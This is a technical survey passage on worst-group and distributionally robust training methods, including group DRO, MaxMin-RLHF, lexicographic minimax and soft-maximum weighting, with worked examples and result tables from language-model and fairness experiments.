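Discarding prompts can also distort the balance between tasks when a model trains on several. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Countdown (number puzzles), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). ARC had many more prompts without a gradient than Zebra did, so it had less influence on training than its weight implied. Their sampler corrects this by drawing extra prompts from tasks with many such prompts. They also point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right, so a method that sets group weights from this loss can treat total failure as success. They set the weights from rewards instead.

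Even with rewards, strict worst-task training put nearly all the weight on one task at a time, and Countdown had almost none after the early steps. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the better tasks get too little training. It is less clear how much accuracy is lost, because Countdown was already the strongest task and other methods that kept training on it gained little there. Their own method also accounts for how fast each task is improving. On the three tasks, it beat standard GRPO on both worst-task and average accuracy. On nine tasks, a setting that favoured the worst task raised worst-task accuracy by 16 percentage points over GRPO, but average accuracy fell as they increased this setting.

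### Group DRO over levels of difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group prompts by how often the model currently succeeds on them. They measure this by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. They average each prompt's recent results and sort the prompts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. A prompt changes bins only when its average crosses a boundary by some margin, so random variation does not keep moving it back and forth.

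Each bin $b$ has a score $S_b$, which is a moving average of the bin's mean loss $\bar\ell_b$, and a weight $\omega_b$:

$$S_b \leftarrow 0.88\,S_b + 0.12\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = \exp(0.65\,S_b)$$

The algorithm limits the score to a fixed range and multiplies the advantages of the bin's prompts by $\omega_b$, capped at 15.

Because the score is a moving average rather than a running total, a constant gap of 0.4 between two bins would settle at weights of 56% and 44%, and the better bin would keep contributing. This also makes the method less strict about the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues show that weighting bins this way minimises a smooth version of the worst-group loss, which can exceed the true one by up to $\ln B/\eta_q$ for $B$ bins. With ten bins and $\eta_q = 0.65$, that limit is about 3.5.

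On mathematics and science benchmarks, pass@8 improved for all three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GRPO with bin weights | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.74% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.13% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 8.96% |

The largest gain, 13.13%, is relative and amounts to 7.4 percentage points. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably all look somewhat better than those of a typical checkpoint would. Average accuracy rose on every benchmark at every model size, although in one case only from 14.56% to 14.61%. There is no sign that the improvement lowered accuracy on the better-served benchmarks.

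This may be partly because the method does not concentrate on the prompts with the lowest success rate. It put most of the weight on bins with pass@8 between 60% and 90%. A likely reason is that when every answer fails, the advantages are zero and the loss is low, which is the ambiguity Ramesh and colleagues describe. Extra weight on those prompts would have achieved little anyway.

In a smaller test on mathematics problems, Panaganti and colleagues compared their moving-average weights with a version of group DRO that used fixed problem categories. The fixed-category version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups and reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.7%. The moving-average version spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. Plain GRPO reached 33.9%. The version with more widely spread weight did better even on the worst group, though the two versions also defined their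 groups differently.

Panaganti and colleagues also tried changing the number of answers per prompt instead of the weights. The average stayed at four, but the number ranged from about 2 to 12 across bins. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, four answers include at least one correct answer 19% of the time and twelve do so 46% of the time, so more of the hard prompts produce a gradient. Pass@8 rose by between 9% and 11%, about as much as it did when they changed the weights.

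### People with conflicting preferences

Language models also learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers with high predicted reward. When groups have different preferences, a single reward model tends to reflect those of the majority.

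*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a separate reward model for each group. Its algorithm is the exact-maximum version of worst-group training, so at every step it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model for that group only.

They tested it on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 standing in for the people. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model:

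| Pair and group | Worst-group training | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 majority for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Worst-group training did best in every row, so it did no obvious harm to the better-off groups. With majorities of 2:1 or 6:1, a single reward model sometimes served group A better, but by no more than about one point. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences this small mean little. Chakraborty and colleagues also did not measure how well the model could have served the better-off group without making the other worse off, so their comparison could not reveal a stall.

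In their smaller experiment, the majority wanted film reviews with a positive tone and the minority wanted short ones. Worst-group training produced reviews that were both. A short review can easily be positive, so these preferences differ but don't really conflict, whereas excess-loss training can stall when groups do conflict. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives in this way can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

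In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO directly to the pairs of answers, without a reward model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The weights rose for the two groups on which the model did worst and fell for the other three. The highest group loss ended lower than with ordinary preference training, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed.

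As with levelling down, the gap would narrow if the better groups' losses rose. The prompts named the country, so the model could in principle learn a different answer for each country, and helping one need not have harmed another. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They suggest mixing the average loss back in, but leave open how much to use.

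## Adding a second criterion so that every group keeps a gradient

Excess-loss training changes which group counts as the worst, but its gradient still comes only from the worst groups, so the others can stall. A more direct fix is to also reward improvement in groups that are not the worst. Some methods keep the smallest possible worst-group loss and use a second criterion to choose among the models that reach it. Others change the objective so that every group's loss always has some weight.

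### Choosing only among efficient models

Minimax Pareto fairness, which Martinez and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for the smallest worst-group loss within the set $\mathcal{P}$ of Pareto-efficient models:

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

The restriction rules out unnecessary harm, and in the separate-parameter example it leaves only $u = 1$, $v = 2$.

Gradient descent cannot test directly whether a model is efficient, so the algorithm searches over group weights instead. Any model that minimises a weighted sum of the group losses is efficient if all the weights are positive. The search has four steps:

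1. Start with positive weights and train a model to minimise the weighted sum.
2. Find the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss so far, and move the weights part of the way towards them.
3. Train again with the new weights, and keep the model if its worst-group loss is the lowest yet.
4. Repeat, making the changes in the weights smaller as the rounds go on.

A group's weight can shrink in step 2, but it never reaches zero. Unlike the online algorithm for group DRO, this method trains a model to convergence in each round, so even a tiny weight is enough to bring group 2 to its attainable loss in the separate-parameter example. The drawback is that every round requires solving a full training problem.

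In the shared-parameter example, equal weights give $w \approx 0.15$. If the first update moves the weights halfway towards group 1, they become 75% and 25%, and $w$ rises to 0.35. Later rounds bring $w$ closer to 1, which is group DRO's solution, but never reach it, because any positive weight on group 2 keeps $w$ below 1. Martinez and colleagues overlook such cases when they claim in Theorem 4.1 that positive weights can produce every efficient model if the losses are convex. In the earlier example of two groups of patients with the same test result, predicting 50% for everyone is efficient, but only a weight of exactly zero on the second group produces it. This exception matters little in practice, because the weights can come as close to zero as needed.

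They tested the method on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. The eight groups combined age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. Accuracy on new patients was as follows:

| Training method | All patients | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
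| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The last row adds a correction intended to equalize accuracy across groups. It narrowed the largest gap between groups from 17 points to 11, but mean accuracy over the groups fell by six points and the worst group's accuracy did not improve. This is close to the unnecessary harm that the method is meant to prevent.

On photographs of skin lesions, with each diagnosis as a group, the method lowered the worst group's Brier score from 0.64 under equal sampling to 0.56, but the mean over groups worsened from 0.42 to 0.46. On income prediction, all the methods performed about equally well. The comparisons did not include ordinary group DRO, so they show that attending to the worst group can help, but not how much the efficiency requirement adds.

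Tanji and colleagues consider the requirement redundant for convex losses, but the separate-parameter example shows that it isn't. The error probably starts in Proposition 2, where they claim that any minimiser of a weighted sum is efficient, even if some weights are zero. In the example, if all the weight is on group 1, every value of $v$ minimises the sum, so a minimiser need not be efficient. Their experiments avoid the problem because each loss includes a penalty on large parameters, which makes the loss curve upwards in every direction.

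Their own method also searches over group weights, but picks the efficient model that scores best on a fairness measure the user chooses. In 102 classification tests, it reduced one measure of unfairness from 0.337 under worst-group training to 0.295, with the same accuracy of 76.3%.

### Lexicographic minimax

With three or more groups, several efficient models can share the smallest worst-group loss. Suppose two models each have a worst-group loss of 0.6. The other two groups have losses of 0.5 and 0 under the first model, and 0.3 and 0.3 under the second. Breaking the tie by average loss selects the first model.

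Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, ask why concern for the worst-off should end after one group. Their criterion, lexicographic minimax, minimises the worst loss, then the second worst among the remaining models, then the third worst, and so on. It selects the second model. Write $L_{(j)}(\theta)$ for the $j$-th highest group loss and $\Theta_0$ for the set of all models. For $j = 1, 2, \dots$ the definition is

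$$\gamma_j = \min_{\theta \in \Theta_{j-1}} L_{(j)}(\theta), \qquad \Theta_j = \{\theta \in \Theta_{j-1} : L_{(j)}(\theta) = \gamma_j\}$$

The result is always Pareto-efficient. If another model dominated it, that model's losses, sorted from highest to lowest, would be no higher in any position and lower in at least one, so the procedure would have chosen it instead.

The criterion also removes the stall that remained under excess-loss training in the example with two conflicting groups and a third independent one. Training first brings $w$ to 0, where both conflicting groups have a loss of 1, and then lowers the third group's loss to 0. ReMiDi's sequence of games works in a similar way, but it fixes the agent's behaviour rather than the losses after each round.

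The definition is hard to use directly because a limit on the second-highest loss is not a convex constraint. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0.5 and 0 on two groups, and another has 0 and 0.5. The second-highest error is 0 for both classifiers. If a coin toss picks the classifier, each group has an expected error of 0.25, so mixing two models that meet a limit of 0 produces one that breaks it.

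Diana and colleagues therefore limit the sum of the $j$ highest losses. This sum is the largest total over any set of $j$ groups, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Once earlier rounds have fixed the $j-1$ highest losses, a limit on the sum is a limit on the $j$-th, so the exact solutions are the same. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Minimise the largest group loss and record the result, $\eta_1$.
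2. Minimise the largest sum of two group losses, while keeping every single loss at or below $\eta_1$. Record the result, $\eta_2$.
3. Continue with sums of three groups, then four, keeping all the earlier limits.

Each round is a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor sorts the group losses, finds the limit that the current model exceeds by most, and penalises the groups involved. The learner then trains on those groups. The auditor only has to sort one list, even though there are exponentially many sets of groups. With two groups, the second round minimises the total loss among the solutions that minimise the worst-group loss, which gives $u = 1$, $v = 2$ in the separate-parameter example.

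### Ties that hold only approximately

Training never finds the smallest worst-group loss exactly, so any method that chooses among the optimal models needs a tolerance. Diana and colleagues show that even a tiny tolerance can change the answer a great deal. In their example there are two classifiers and all random mixtures of them. With a tolerance of 0.01, the error rates are:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
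|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal mixture | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exact lexicographic solution is the first classifier, because any use of the second raises the worst error above 0.50. If the first round allows a worst error of 0.51, the equal mixture is also allowed, and its second-highest error is much lower. But the lowest error rises from 0 to 0.25. The jump is just as large with a tolerance of 0.0001 if the second classifier's error on group 1 is 0.5002.

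A test that compared each sorted error with its exact value would reject the mixture, even though the mixture is a sensible choice. Diana and colleagues instead accept a model if it satisfies the successive requirements for some set of tolerances below a stated limit. They prove that, under this definition and with enough data from each group, a model that is approximately lexicographic on the training data remains so on new data.

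The shared-parameter example is sensitive in the same way. Its exact lexicographic solution is $w = 1$, with losses of 0.60 for group 1 and 0.55 for group 2. If the rule accepts any model whose worst-group loss is within 0.001 of the minimum, $w$ can fall to 0.9 and group 2's loss to 0.45. A tolerance of 0.01 allows $w \approx 0.68$ and a group 2 loss of 0.26. The tolerance therefore determines how much group 2 benefits, though developers may think of it as a numerical detail.

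It may be better to choose the tolerance deliberately. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that let the user relax the worst-group requirement by a chosen amount and see how this affects overall accuracy. A developer could then say openly that a rise of 0.01 in the worst group's loss is acceptable if it helps the others enough.

### A minimum weight for every group

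The simplest change to the objective is to mix in some of the average loss. With $m$ groups and a mixing share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$(1-\beta) \max_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{m} \sum_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same as setting a minimum weight for each group. The worst-group term lets the adversary distribute a total weight of $1-\beta$ among the groups in any way, and the average adds $\beta/m$ to each group. The combined weights can be any set that sums to one and gives each group at least $\beta/m$. With two groups and $\beta = 0.1$, each group's weight is at least 5%.

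All the weights are now positive, so for convex losses every solution is Pareto-efficient. In the separate-parameter example, group 2 reaches a loss of 0. In the shared-parameter example, group 1 is still the worst and has 95% of the weight. The gradients then balance where

$$0.95 \times 0.2\,(1-w) = 0.05 \times 1.1\,w$$

which gives $w \approx 0.78$. Group 1's loss rises from 0.600 to 0.605, and group 2's falls from 0.55 to 0.33.

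Since the new solution minimises the mixed objective, the worst-group loss can rise by at most $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the fall in the average loss, which is one ninth of the fall when $\beta = 0.1$. In the example, the average loss falls by 0.107 and the worst-group loss rises by 0.005, below the limit of 0.012.

The average here counts every group equally. An average over training examples would give a rare group a much lower minimum weight. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the bird data, so with $\beta = 0.1$ their minimum weight would be 0.12%, instead of the 2.5% they get when the four groups count equally.

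### The mean of the worst groups

Averaging the $k$ highest group losses is another way to spread the gradient. Soma and colleagues describe this objective as capping the weight the adversary can give any group at $1/k$. They recommend it when a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate, as can happen when an algorithm defines the groups and some make little sense.

Even with a cap on the weights, some groups can have no weight, such as seven out of ten groups when $k = 3$. The stall returns in the separate-parameter example if we add a third group with loss $0.5 + (s-1)^2$, where $s$ is a new parameter. The mean of the two highest losses cannot fall below 0.55, the average of the minimum losses of groups 1 and 3. Once the mean reaches 0.55, group 2 has no gradient if its loss is below 0.5, so its loss can stay anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

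Soma and colleagues also consider a more general objective, in which the weight depends on a group's rank:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j L_{(j)}(\theta), \qquad \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_m \ge 0$$

Group DRO sets $\alpha_1 = 1$ and the other weights to 0. Averaging the $k$ worst group losses corresponds to setting the first $k$ weights to $1/k$ and the rest to 0. If every $\alpha_j$ is positive, lowering any group's loss lowers the objective, so the solutions are efficient and every group keeps some gradient.

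They add that steeply falling weights correspond to lexicographic minimax. This holds only as a limit in the shared-parameter example, because any positive $\alpha_2$ moves $w$ below 1. Steep weights also work poorly in training. If each of ten weights is a tenth of the one before, the best-served group gets about one billionth of the gradient, which is not zero but is too small to improve the group in any practical training run.

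### The soft maximum

Many recent methods instead penalise the adversary for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, and a temperature $\tau$ sets its strength:

$$\max_q \; \Big[ \sum_g q_g L_g - \tau \sum_g q_g \ln(m q_g) \Big]$$

At the maximum, a small shift of weight between two groups must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to each weight, $L_g - \tau(\ln(m q_g) + 1)$, must therefore be the same for all groups. Solving for the weights gives

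$$q_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\tau}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\tau}}$$

and putting them back into the objective gives

$$\tau \ln \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_g e^{L_g/\tau} \Big)$$

This is a soft maximum, which is at most $\tau \ln m$ below the true maximum and never above it. Its gradient is a weighted average of the group gradients, and every weight $q_g$ is positive. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one brings the objective close to group DRO's.

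In principle, the penalty removes the stall at any temperature above zero. Suppose, however, that $\tau = 0.05$ and that group 2's loss is 0.6 below group 1's. The ratio of their weights is

$$e^{-0.6/0.05} = e^{-12} \approx 0.000006$$

so group 2 has about six millionths of the gradient. In the separate-parameter example, let group 1 be at its floor of 0.6 and group 2 have a loss of 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the time group 2 needs to reach a loss of 0.01 depends on the weights as follows:

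| Weights | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 16 |
| Minimum weight of 5% | 161 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 0.2$ | about 125 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 0.05$ | about 500,000 |

At the lower temperature, group 2 would appear to have stopped improving throughout any ordinary training run, so training would not reach the solution that the theory guarantees.

The usual group DRO algorithm has a similar formula for its weights, but its temperature falls over time. After $t$ steps, the weights are a softmax of each group's average past loss with temperature $1/(\eta_q t)$. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the temperature falls to 0.05 after 2,000 steps. A fixed penalty keeps the temperature constant. It also lets the weights respond to current losses, so a group that gets worse can regain weight without first offsetting a long history of low losses.

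The right temperature depends on the units of the loss. For a gap of 0.6, $\tau = 0.2$ leaves the better of two groups with about 5% of the weight. If the losses were ten times as large, as they can be for long speech recordings, the same temperature would leave that group with about one part in ten trillion. A fixed floor of 5% on each group's weight would not change.

### Two recent methods and their ablations

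*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* applies the penalty to a network that learns from unlabelled speech. The network receives a recording with some stretches replaced by noise and predicts labels for those stretches. The labels come from four codebooks, which are fixed random lists of reference points, and each codebook is a group. The groups share most of the network, but each has its own output layer. The algorithm multiplies an output layer's gradient by the group's weight, so the output layer of a group with zero weight does not learn.

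At one training step without the penalty, the hardest codebook had all the weight, even though its loss was only 0.04 higher than the next hardest's (3.35 versus 3.31). With the penalty, the four losses at one step ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and the weights from 23% to 28%. These weights almost exactly match the soft-maximum formula at $\tau = 1$.

After this stage, the researchers trained a separate recogniser for each of five languages. The average word error rates were:

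| Weights on the codebooks | Average word error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% |
| No penalty ($\tau = 0$) | 9.1% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 8.6% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 8.4% |
| $\tau = 1.5$ | 8.6% |

Without the penalty, worst-group training did slightly worse than equal weights, but at $\tau = 1$ it did better in all five languages. The improvement is half a percentage point, from one reported result per setting, so it could partly be chance. The groups were codebooks, not languages, and the word error rates don't show whether the easier codebooks had stopped improving.

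*STaR-DRO* uses a floor. The task is to label messages between patients and clinicians by type, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and to quote the supporting words. There are nine types, which serve as groups. The method keeps a moving average of each group's loss, divides it by the average for the groups in the current batch, and uses the result to update adversarial weights that can be exactly zero. These weights do not multiply the losses directly. If $G$ is the number of groups, group $g$ instead has the multiplier

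$$m_g = 1 + (U-1) \left( \max\Big\{0, \frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\Big\} \right)^{0.75}$$

where $U$ is the largest multiplier allowed, between 10 and 30 in the experiments. A group with a below-average adversarial weight keeps a multiplier of 1. Even if one group has all the adversarial weight and $U = 10$, each of the other eight still contributes one eighteenth of the total weight, assuming equal amounts of data. The training schedule also protects the easier groups, because reweighting begins only in the second of three passes through the data.

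The researchers left out one component of STaR-DRO at a time when fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for the type of message:

| Method | Change in F1 | Mean loss, all groups | Mean loss, frequent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| Group DRO | −2.11 | 0.301 | 0.332 |
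| STaR-DRO | +1.13 | 0.293 | 0.309 |
| Without the multiplier formula | −0.55 | 0.310 | 0.346 |
| Without the moving average | +0.07 | 0.310 | 0.335 |
| Without rescaling | +0.27 | 0.319 | 0.341 |

Removing the multiplier formula did the most damage to F1 and to the frequent groups. *STaR-DRO* attributes this to suppressing easier groups that still provide useful training, but the evidence does not isolate that cause. The formula sets both a minimum and a maximum, so removing it does not separate their effects. Frequent groups also had higher losses than rare ones under ordinary fine-tuning, so they were not the easy groups in this experiment.

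Group DRO lowered F1 by 1.9 points on average for the three smaller Llama models and raised it from 79.2 to 80.0 for the largest. STaR-DRO reached 81.5 on the largest model and gained about one point on each of the two middle sizes. It made almost no difference on the smallest (77.8 against 77.9), although the paper reports an improvement at all four sizes. Over all the models tested, the loss was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group, so the gains for the hardest groups did not come from generally making the other groups worse.

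### The repairs on both examples

The table shows the group losses each objective produces in the two examples if training solves it exactly. In the separate-parameter example, group 1's loss always ends at 0.6, so the table lists only group 2's.

| Objective | Separate: group 2's loss | Shared: $w$ | Shared: group 1's loss | Shared: group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
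| Minimax Pareto or lexicographic | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 0.05$ | 0 | 0.87 | 0.602 | 0.420 |
| Worst-group loss plus 10% average | 0 | 0.78 | 0.605 | 0.331 |
| Lowest average with no loss above 0.61 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.610 | 0.257 |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 0.2$ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.616 | 0.196 |
| Worst-group excess loss | 0 | 0.30 | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| Average loss, equal groups | 0 | 0.15 | 0.672 | 0.013 |

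Every repair fixes the separate-parameter example in theory, but the soft maximum at $\tau = 0.05$ is too slow to do so in practice. Choosing among the optimal models leaves the shared-parameter example unchanged, because only one model is optimal. The other repairs all make group 1 slightly worse. The mean of the two worst groups has no separate row because, with only two groups, it is the average loss.

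The first part of the move away from $w = 1$, from group DRO to the soft maximum at $\tau = 0.05$, lowers group 2's loss by about 80 times as much as it raises group 1's. Between excess-loss and average-loss training, the ratio is only 1.6. Someone who gives strong priority to the worst-off group might accept the first trade-off and refuse the second.

Noise also affects the methods differently. If group 1's attainable loss were 6 instead of 0.6, both soft maximums would go back almost exactly to $w = 1$, because the larger gap would leave group 2 with almost no weight. The mixture with 10% average loss would stay at 0.78, and excess-loss training would stay at 0.30.

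A weight floor can also be combined with excess loss. In the shared-parameter example, adding 10% of the average to the worst-group excess loss leaves $w$ at 0.30, because both groups already have more than the minimum weight. In the example with two conflicting groups and a third independent group, the same combination reaches $w = 0$ and $v = 2$, which excess loss alone does not guarantee.
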